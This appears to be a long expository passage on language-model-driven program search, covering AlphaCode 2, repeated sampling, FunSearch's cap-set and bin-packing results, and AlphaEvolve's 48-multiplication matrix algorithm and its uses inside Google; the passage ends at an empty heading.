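On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43 percent, compared with 25 percent for the original. It ranked above an estimated 85 percent of participants. Like the original's, its solve rate grew roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, but from a much higher start. It needed about 100 samples to match the original's result with a million, and Google DeepMind describes it as more than 10,000 times as sample efficient.

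That gain should be credited to the whole system, because the model, the training data and the selection method all changed at once. It also means that a given result needs less selection. Choosing one program from 100 samples shifts the output distribution at most 3.6 nats from the proposal distribution, compared with 12.8 nats for a million samples. A search can therefore appear to select less strongly just because training has made the model more likely to propose a correct program.

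Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether repeated sampling helps in the same way with other models and tasks. They measured coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, covered 0.02 percent of the CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. For many models and tasks, they could describe coverage c after k samples with the formula

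c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through Gemma-2B's two results has a = −8.5 and b = −0.13, so every tenfold increase in samples brings the logarithm of coverage about a quarter of the way to zero, where coverage would be complete. The formula is only approximate, and some curves don't follow it closely. There were also outright failures. Pythia, a family of models with probably less code in their training data, solved no CodeContests problem even with 10,000 samples.

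Repeated sampling can also be cheap. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs with five attempts at each, for about $11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7 percent with one attempt at each, for $51. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek's model fixed 56 percent, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent.

These bugs come with tests that show whether a fix is correct. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues found that coverage for one model rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000, so a correct answer was nearly always among the samples. But the system still had to choose one answer. Taking the most common answer, or the one that another model scored highest, improved accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

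AI systems have since moved far beyond AlphaCode's level in contest programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes two results by OpenAI systems. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a system solved all twelve problems and would have taken first place. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, a system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, after several failed attempts at the two hardest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that two of those five problems were solved by none of the twelve human finalists.

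Some of the newest systems also learn from failed attempts. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes GenCorrect, which repeatedly writes, evaluates and refines programs. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, further training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 130 points to 291. GenCorrect raised the score to 468, above the gold medal threshold of 438.3. A larger system guided by these results entered the 2026 contest under the same time and submission limits as the students and scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with a best human score of 498.27.

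## FunSearch: evolving short programs that build cap sets

Unlike AlphaCode, FunSearch puts its best programs back into the prompt. Google DeepMind (2023) presented it as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its results. The name FunSearch is short for "searching in the function space", because the system searches for a short program that builds a mathematical object rather than for the object itself. Its best-known results are about cap sets.

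### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a grid that wraps around at its edges. In n dimensions, each point is a list of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, so the grid has 3ⁿ points. Adding points means adding their matching entries and keeping the remainder after division by 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their sum is zero in every entry.

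Scientific American introduces the problem with the card game Set, whose cards differ in the shape, colour, shading and number of their symbols. Each of these four features has three options, so each card is a point in four dimensions. Players look for combinations of cards that form lines, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no such combination.

In two dimensions there are nine points, which form a three-by-three grid. Take the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). There are four ways to choose three of them:

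- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

No sum is (0,0), so the four points are a cap set. A cap set in this grid can't have five points. Each row is a line, so it can hold at most two of the five, and the rows must hold two, two and one. One point, P, is therefore alone in its row. Three other lines pass through P, and each contains one point from each of the other two rows. The other four chosen points lie on these three lines, so two of them share a line, and together with P they make up the whole line, which a cap set can't contain.

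Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points and therefore 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible sets, or about 10¹⁹⁷⁵, too many to check. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and its construction combined cap sets from lower dimensions in a complicated way.

### A builder that cannot make an invalid set

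The team wrote most of the program by hand and let FunSearch change only one function in it. This *priority function* takes a single point and returns a number. The fixed part, which the team calls the skeleton, builds a set as follows:

1. Compute the priority of every point.
2. Add the point with the highest priority to the set. If several points tie, take the first in dictionary order.
3. Rule out every point that would complete a line with the new point and one already in the set.
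4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no points are left.

This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. It produces a valid cap set whatever the priority function returns. A bad function only leads to a small set, so the evaluator just has to count the points.

FunSearch started from a function that returns 0 for every point, so all points tie. In two dimensions the builder then produces the four points above, and in n dimensions it produces all the points made only of 0s and 1s. It never adds a point that contains a 2, because changing all the 2s to 0s gives one earlier point, changing them all to 1s gives another, and the three form a line. The starting function therefore scores 2ⁿ, or 256 in eight dimensions.

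In two dimensions, every order produces a cap set of 4 points. The order starts to matter in three dimensions, where the starting function gives 8 points and the largest cap set has 9.

The priority function receives no information about which points are already in the set. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) calls it perhaps surprising that such simple functions work so well, and reports that functions given this information did no better.

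### The loop

The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code, as the proposer, without further training. They chose a fast model over a slower and better one because the search needs so many samples, on the order of a million for most of the results.

Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, renamed priority_v0 and priority_v1, with the better one second. The prompt ends with the first line of a third function, priority_v2, and Codey writes the rest. The prompt doesn't include the builder or the evaluator. Codey just continues what looks like a file in which someone is improving a function version by version.

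For each prompt, Codey wrote four functions at temperature 1. The software sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, so the proposals were, if anything, more ordinary than the model's unrestricted output.

The evaluator runs each new program with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch throws away programs that fail and stores all the others, including those that score worse than the functions in their prompt. Selection happens when the system chooses which stored programs to show in the next prompt. It first groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs, then picks group i with probability

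P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T), summed over all groups j

where sᵢ is the group's score. The temperature T starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero over 30,000 stored programs, then jumps back to 0.1. If s is simply the size of the cap set, a group whose sets have one more point is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. Within a group, shorter programs have an advantage.

Such strict selection could easily trap the search in a dead end. To reduce this risk, FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called *islands*, each starting with a copy of the initial program. It takes both functions in a prompt from the same island and stores the new programs there. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

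FunSearch repeatedly puts earlier programs back into its prompts, so the limit of 12.8 nats for a single round of a million samples does not apply. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model's suggestions as marginal improvements on programs already in the population, and such improvements can accumulate over a long lineage.

### 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record and twice as many as its starting function produced. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. If each run drew about a million samples, each success took about 35 million samples on average.

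The researchers then worked out a rule for the set. They looked at the points in the order the builder had added them and noticed that the first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A plain list in some other order would have hidden this pattern.

The researchers also noticed that the program checks whether entries in mirrored positions are equal. With the positions numbered from 0 to 7, the mirrored pairs are 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. The first 128 points are exactly the points without zeros in which at least two of these pairs match. With a few more conditions for the other points, the researchers could write down the whole set without the builder. The rule closely resembles one for the largest cap set in six dimensions, which has 112 points and has been known since the 1970s.

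### The symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If the largest one in n dimensions has c points, its growth rate per dimension is c^(1/n). The *capacity* is the smallest number that this rate does not exceed in any dimension, so every cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Four points in two dimensions give 2, and 512 points in eight dimensions give about 2.181. The 112 points in six dimensions already gave 2.196, so the new eight-dimensional record did not improve the bound. The best known lower bound was 2.2180, and the best upper bound was 2.756.

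To improve the lower bound, the team searched for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set is a collection of lists of n entries, where each entry is again 0, 1 or 2. Every list has the same number w of nonzero entries, and no two lists have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions. For any three lists, there must also be a position where their values, in some order, are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. A full-size set has one list for every choice of w positions.

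With a similar greedy builder, FunSearch found a full-size set of 792 lists for n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184. To learn how the program worked, the researchers ran FunSearch on it again with a score that subtracted a tiny penalty for each list that had a high priority but did not fit into the set. The penalties always added up to less than one list, so a larger set always scored higher. They hoped a function that produced fewer such lists would be easier to understand.

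The resulting program was longer but clearer. It divided the 12 positions into four groups of three, such as positions 0, 4 and 8, and compared entries only within a group. Rotating the entries inside any group therefore left a list's priority unchanged. The builder could still have broken this symmetry by skipping some lists, so the researchers checked the finished set and found that it was symmetric too.

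The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the builder to make only symmetric sets. For n = 24, this cut the search space from 3²⁴ lists (about 282 billion) to 7⁸ combinations (about 5.8 million). The new builder works with eight groups of three entries and needs only seven patterns for each group. FunSearch then found admissible sets in much higher dimensions than before.

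| Search | n | w | Lists in the set | Lower bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result before FunSearch | 11 | 7 | 330 | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, all admissible sets | 12 | 7 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

Less than a fifth of the total improvement came before people narrowed the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the improvement the largest in 20 years, but say the new lower bound is still far from the upper bound. The improvement closed about 0.4 percent of the gap between the old lower bound and the upper bound.

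However, people discovered the symmetry from the search's results. Fewer than 1 percent of the full-size sets for n = 12 and w = 7 are symmetric, yet three of the five runs found a full-size set, and all three found a symmetric one. The team thinks this happened because symmetric functions are shorter to write and a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar traits. If so, the search was helped by the model's tendency to propose ordinary code.

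The loop's selection strength also doesn't reflect the effect of narrowing the search. Narrowing leaves the proposer's probabilities for a given prompt unchanged but changes what each program builds. If a person changes the surrounding code that builds the cap set, an equally ordinary proposal can lead to a much stronger result.

### Packing bins

The team also used FunSearch on online bin packing, a practical problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. Two common, simple rules are first fit, which puts each item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it into the bin with the least room to spare. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the available bins for each new item.

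The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum. The larger tests drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the distribution of item sizes in many real scheduling problems.

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items, uniform sizes | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items, uniform sizes | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
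| 5,000 items, Weibull sizes | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items, Weibull sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Many of the evolved functions put an item into a nearly full bin only if it fits very tightly, and otherwise choose a bin with more room. In the tests with uniform sizes, best fit often leaves gaps of 18 or 19, which nothing can fill because the smallest item has size 20.

A score here is weaker evidence than the size of a cap set, because it measures only how well a function packs one collection of items, and a function could do that by accident. The team therefore evolved the functions on one collection, chose among them on another, and measured the results above on new problems. The functions still performed well, even though some of the new problems were much larger than those used in the search.

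FunSearch has also had some success with other problems. In one from information theory, about sending messages without errors, it found a set of 754 elements. The largest known before that had 748.

### What the search needed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time to see which mattered. The task was to find the symmetric admissible set of 3,003 lists, and each run used about 2.5 million programs.

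| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| The starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No priority function: the program must list the candidates in order | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

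Five runs are too few to distinguish 2 successes from 1 or even 0. The average set size is more informative, and removing the priority function or always using the starting prompt reduced it the most. StarCoder did only slightly worse than Codey, and its sets were still large enough to beat the earlier bound on capacity.

Random changes did much worse. Even after more than 50 million programs, the best run was still at least 240 lists short and had stopped improving. The team had designed these changes with FunSearch's best programs in mind, but kept finding operations they had forgotten to include. The results still exceeded the team's expectations, which suggests that the builder and the evolutionary loop account for a good deal of FunSearch's performance.

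The team also tried a SAT solver, a standard program for finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver found a full-size set for n = 9 but not for n = 10 on its own, and reached n = 11 when given restrictions that a mathematician had worked out by hand.

A FunSearch run is cheap compared with training a model. The team estimated that two million samples from StarCoder would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

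According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, the score reflects even small improvements, and people can isolate one part of the program to evolve. They give theorem proving as an example of a task outside its scope, since it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

### Whether the model understood anything

FunSearch found its record set after a tiny number of attempts compared with the 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) reject the idea that this shows the language model, Codey, understood something about cap sets. They point out that Codey's training data apparently had nothing to do with cap sets and that its learning algorithm was completely general.

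They see FunSearch as a form of brute-force search that generates and tests more candidates than any person could follow, using the same method for every subject. They think such a search suits statements that a single example can prove, such as "there is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions". It could not show that 512 is the maximum, because that would mean ruling out every larger set.

Their conclusion about understanding is plausible, but the training data is weak evidence for it, since a model could apply general mathematical knowledge to a new problem. The prompts are better evidence, because they gave Codey two functions and a short comment on what their output was for, but not how the builder would use it. The huge number of possible sets is also misleading, because the builder makes only valid cap sets and reaches 256 points without the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues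 themselves describe the model as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas, and believe it uses little context about the problem.

But "brute force" is an incomplete description of FunSearch. Random changes to the code failed even with 20 times as many programs, so it matters that the model's changes draw on patterns in human-written code. Sampling from a fixed prompt also failed, so using earlier results to guide the search matters too.

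Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch also succeeded because the objects mathematicians look for are often highly structured, so a short program can describe them. The largest admissible set contains more than 200,000 lists, but the function used to build it is only a few lines long. A search that favours short programs therefore tends to find structured objects.

Dean and Naibo object that the team gives no evidence for this explanation. They also note that a very short program could find the true maximum by trying every possible set, so shortness alone can't explain much. But that program would never finish within 30 seconds, so the explanation could still be right for programs that are both short and fast. Nobody had tested this when Dean and Naibo wrote.

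### Later versions

*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) presents an open version of FunSearch for mathematicians without expertise in machine learning or access to large computers. Jordan Ellenberg also worked on the original FunSearch and helped prove the upper bound of 2.756. The team tested seven language models on cap sets in eight dimensions, running each model eight times.

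No run came near the record. The best sets had 448 points, and the models' averages ranged from 348 to 390. A model's price was a poor guide to its performance. GPT-4o cost $20 per run and averaged 388 points, while Codestral Mamba cost 50 cents and averaged 390.

The team warns that any model trained after the original paper came out may have seen the record-breaking program, so a good result could come from memory. The same problem affects any attempt to test new models on published discoveries. The low scores suggest that the models were not simply reproducing the program, but it may still have influenced what they wrote.

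Longer runs did not help either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of eight short runs reached 379 points for a total of $4, while two runs with 50 times the budget of a short run reached 370 and 349 for $25 each. The team suspects that the model is too strongly influenced by its own earlier programs, which keep reappearing in its prompts. Several fresh starts may therefore be a better use of the same money than one long run.

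In *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the language model marks parts of its program as adjustable and lists several options for each. A separate search tries combinations of these options, guided by the scores, and keeps the best ones for later prompts. One answer with three adjustable parts and three options for each gives 27 programs. *X-evolve* reports needing up to 100 times fewer calls to the language model than earlier leading systems.

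X-evolve found a symmetric admissible set for n = 27 and w = 19, which raised the lower bound on capacity to 2.2203. Its prompts included a hint to compare mirrored and neighbouring entries, and X-evolve reports that this hint helped greatly. So people steered this search towards symmetry too, this time through the prompt.

The program behind the new bound had about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of options. Picking one of them applies up to 34.5 nats of selection compared with choosing at random, far more than a single round with a million samples can apply. A search can therefore select very strongly within a single answer from the language model, even an ordinary one.

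## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs with stronger models

FunSearch evolves one short function, and people write all the code around it. Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of code in any programming language, and it uses much stronger language models to generate proposals. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes how the system works and what it found in its first year.

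### What the user supplies

A user gives AlphaEvolve a program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks that the system may change, and everything else stays fixed, like the skeleton in FunSearch. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator is usually a Python function and can return several scores.

The user also decides what the evolved program should do. It can contain the solution itself, build the solution from scratch as in FunSearch, or search for the solution within a time limit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study of 67 problems, also uses the last option, called search mode. Novikov and colleagues suspect that building a solution directly works best for highly symmetric objects, because the code for those is short, and that searching works better for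 objects without symmetry.

### From prompt to database

To start each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and several other programs that did well from its database, and a component called the prompt sampler combines them and their scores into a prompt. In the white paper's example, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with an average score of 0.513, the current version with 0.624, and an instruction to propose a new idea based on expert knowledge of machine learning.

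FunSearch's prompts contained little besides two earlier functions, but AlphaEvolve's can also include equations, research papers and the output of earlier programs. The sampler can choose at random between several wordings to make the proposals more varied. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues call this meta-prompt evolution.

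Whether a proposal counts as mild depends on its prompt, so a user can make quite unusual ideas count as mild by choosing what the model reads, for example by adding a paper about a rare technique.

AlphaEvolve's proposals came from two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster and supplies most of the variety, while Pro occasionally makes a better suggestion that advances the search. In the version Google now sells, users can set each model's share of the calls, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. For a given prompt, the proposal distribution is then an average of the models' distributions, weighted by these shares.

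The model usually replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the current code and gives its replacement. In the image classifier example, one reply extended the network from three blocks to six and replaced Adam, a standard training algorithm, with its common variant AdamW. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

AlphaEvolve then tests the new program in stages. The program first runs on small or easy cases and moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough. Dropping weak programs early saves a lot of computing time, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines.

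When a quality such as simplicity is hard to measure with code, another language model can grade the program, and AlphaEvolve adds the grade to the scores or discards programs that fail. This weakens the advantage Chen and Jiang saw in judging programs by running them, since part of the score now comes from a language model instead. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimized AlphaEvolve for this kind of feedback.

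Even when only one score mattered, the team often got better results on it by optimizing others as well. They think this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

The database preserves variety by combining islands, as in FunSearch, with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each kind, much like Lehman and colleagues' grid of robots. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that can define a kind. A long program can then survive even if a short one scores higher, and later rounds may build on the long one. The white paper only outlines the database and gives no selection formula like FunSearch's, so a run's selection strength cannot be calculated from it.

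### Thousands of samples instead of millions

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialized chips at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
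| Effect of stronger models | No benefit from larger ones | Better results |
| Content of prompts | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or more |

This comparison describes typical use, not a controlled experiment. The models, prompts, problems and evaluators all changed, so the table cannot show which change reduced the number of samples. Stronger models are a likely cause, since a model needs fewer samples when more of its programs are good, as with AlphaCode 2.

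AlphaEvolve can also use more computing time than FunSearch, even though it needs fewer samples. If a million FunSearch programs each ran for the full 30 seconds, testing them would take about 8,300 hours of computing time. Testing two thousand AlphaEvolve programs for 100 hours each would take 200,000 hours. Most AlphaEvolve runs take far less time than this, because many problems have fast evaluators and the staged tests stop weak programs early. But because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, it can use evaluators that would be too slow for FunSearch.

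### Why one multiplication matters

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two of them combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the top-right entry of the product AB is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The product has four entries and each needs two multiplications, so the ordinary method takes eight.

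In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his seven products as

- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

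The entries of the result are then p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ (top left), p₁ + p₂ (top right), p₃ + p₆ (bottom left) and p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃ (bottom right). For the top right, p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The entries a₁₁, b₁₂ and so on can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. This works because Strassen's formulas always keep the factors from A on the left and those from B on the right. The order matters because swapping two matrices, unlike two numbers, usually changes their product.

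Any method of this kind that multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications also works for larger matrices, by treating them as 4×4 arrangements of blocks, splitting those blocks again, and so on. If n = 4ᵏ, there are k levels, and two n×n matrices take

rᵏ = n^(log₄ r) multiplications.

The exponent is log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 for Strassen's method and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792 for the new one. The new method uses only 2 percent fewer multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but the difference grows with each level of recursion. For n = 4,096 there are six levels, so Strassen's method uses about 13.8 billion multiplications (49⁶) and the new one uses about 12.2 billion (48⁶), which is 12 percent fewer. The ordinary method uses 68.7 billion.

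### How the search found it

AlphaEvolve's language models did not write down the 48 products. They improved a program that looked for them.

Specifying an algorithm like Strassen's means choosing which entries of A and B to combine in each product, and how to add each product into the result, so that the unwanted terms cancel. For 4×4 matrices, each product needs 16 coefficients for A, 16 for B and 16 for the result. An algorithm with 48 products is therefore a table of 2,304 numbers. The starting program filled this table with random numbers, measured how far the resulting algorithm was from correct matrix multiplication, and adjusted the numbers step by step to reduce the error.

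The evaluator ran each evolved version of this program on several matrix sizes, with multiple random starts for each. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program reached and the share of starts that reached it. The share matters because the smallest number rarely improves. If two programs both reach 49, one from a third of its starts and the other from a tenth, the first is probably the better search program, and the evaluator gives it a higher score. Small improvements can then accumulate long before any program reaches 48.

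Numerical search finds only approximate solutions, so the evaluator also rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the algorithm was exact. The model was prompted to write programs that produced coefficients close to these values.

The program that found the 48 multiplications was the result of 15 mutations. Its main changes were that it

- used AdamW instead of Adam, and started from smaller random numbers,
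- added random noise to the coefficients and to the adjustments,
- penalized coefficients that were large or far from integers and half-integers,
- occasionally replaced coefficients with random values,
- drew 13 of its settings from chosen ranges, where the original had drawn two.

Novikov and colleagues call the changes highly non-trivial, which is fair for the program as a whole. But most of the individual changes are familiar to people who train neural networks, and the model's comments beside them give routine reasons, such as helping with exploration. This suggests the proposals were mild, though the white paper doesn't report how likely the models were to write any of them.

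Fifteen ordinary steps can still have a large effect. Suppose a run makes 15,000 proposals and keeps the best of every thousand as the next parent. Its 15 steps could reach 89 nats of selection along the path, while a single round of 15,000 proposals could reach only 8.6.

Even that figure leaves out the numerical search inside each program. The language models never proposed any of the 2,304 coefficients, so their probabilities don't directly measure how unusual the final algorithm is. People also contributed by choosing the search space. The starting program already made the first random coefficients complex numbers, which include multiples of the square root of −1, so AlphaEvolve did not have to discover that it should use complex numbers.

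### Earlier and later results

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve was the first method to get below 49 multiplications for complex matrices, after 56 years. They note that AlphaTensor, a specialized Google DeepMind system from 2022, found an algorithm with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that other earlier algorithms with fewer than 49 cannot be applied recursively to blocks, so they don't improve the exponent.

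The claim to be first is questionable because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic note an earlier announcement of a similar result. The algorithm itself is correct, as anyone can check by multiplying out the 48 products.

The same three mathematicians then showed that the algorithm doesn't need complex numbers. Their method uses the fact that one multiplication algorithm can be turned into many others. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, then

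(U·A·V⁻¹)·(V·B·W⁻¹) = U·(A·B)·W⁻¹

because V⁻¹·V cancels. One can therefore transform the two inputs, apply the original algorithm and undo the transformation on the result, which gives a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications. They found a transformation that turns all of AlphaEvolve's coefficients into ordinary fractions. To find it, they studied the algorithm's symmetries, and learned that a group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 products from just two. One of the two gives rise to 16 products and the other to 32. As with FunSearch's admissible sets, people found useful structure in the result after the search had ended.

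Multiplications are only part of the cost, because the algorithm also has to add, subtract and scale numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduce these other operations. If there are a of them for each 4×4 product, the total cost for large matrices is about

(1 + a/(r − 16)) · n^(log₄ r)

| Algorithm for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications (r) | Other operations (a) | Approximate total cost for large n |
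|---|---|---|---|
| Improved version of Strassen's | 49 | 156 | 5.73 · n^2.807 |
| First version without complex numbers | 48 | 315 | 10.84 · n^2.792 |
| Version of October 2026 | 48 | 204 | 7.38 · n^2.792 |

By these formulas, the newest version beats Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows, far larger than almost any that people multiply in full. Converting the matrices to a more convenient form first lowers the leading constants to 5.67 and 5, which would bring the break-even point down to about 4,500 rows. But this ignores the extra arithmetic the conversions require, which matters at that size. The result is a mathematical advance, but it has not yet made everyday matrix multiplication faster. Another follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), addresses another practical problem, the rounding errors that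 build up when computers run such algorithms.

AlphaEvolve worked on 54 matrix sizes, including 4×4. It improved the best known number of multiplications for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and did worse on two. One of those two was 6×6, for which it needed 156 multiplications, while the record was 153.

### Removing parts of the system

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing one at a time. They used the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which is to find the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping.

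| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the starting program instead of later ones | Both |
| No context | The prompts left out the background information about the problem | Both |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mix of models | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | Only the function that measures the error could change | Matrices |
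| No meta-prompt evolution | The language model could not add its own instructions | Matrices |

The researchers ran each version three times with different random seeds and plotted its average score against the computing budget. Removing any of the parts made the results worse, and they conclude that each part contributes significantly. The white paper doesn't give figures for how much each removal lowered the score.

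The version without evolution is the most relevant to mild optimization. It used the same kind of proposer and evaluator but could not build on its earlier results, so its poorer scores suggest that accumulated selection accounted for much of the full system's performance. However, this version is only one way to sample repeatedly, and outside researchers have since compared evolutionary loops with their own simple baselines.

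The small-model result supports the claim that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, benefits from stronger models. But the full system used a mix of models partly to make its proposals more varied. Replacing the mix with one small model reduced both strength and variety, so the test can't separate their effects.

### Gains in Google's own systems

The white paper also reports four uses inside Google. The figures come from Google's own measurements on systems that outsiders can't inspect.

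An early version of AlphaEvolve improved how Borg, the software that runs Google's data centers, assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and those processors then go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that scores each machine for a new job. If the job would take a share c of the machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the score is

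−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. A job that takes 10 percent of both gets −2.2. If it takes 10 percent of the processing power but 50 percent of the memory, the score falls to −5.8. The function therefore favors machines with plenty of room where the job uses both resources evenly.

Google tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in all its data centers. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. The function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score wastes resources but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

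AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The team searched on half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers used and tested the result on the other half. The team reported that the search took days, compared with several months of engineering work. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks, so these estimates are rough.

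In one of the other two uses, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's specialized AI chips, known as TPUs, although other design software later in the process independently found the same improvement. In the other, it sped up the compiled code for FlashAttention, a widely used method for a central calculation in language models, by 32 percent in one configuration. AlphaEvolve checked each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

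AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it improved part of its own production. Novikov and colleagues describe these gains as moderate and say they take months to reach the next version.

### Wider use in 2026

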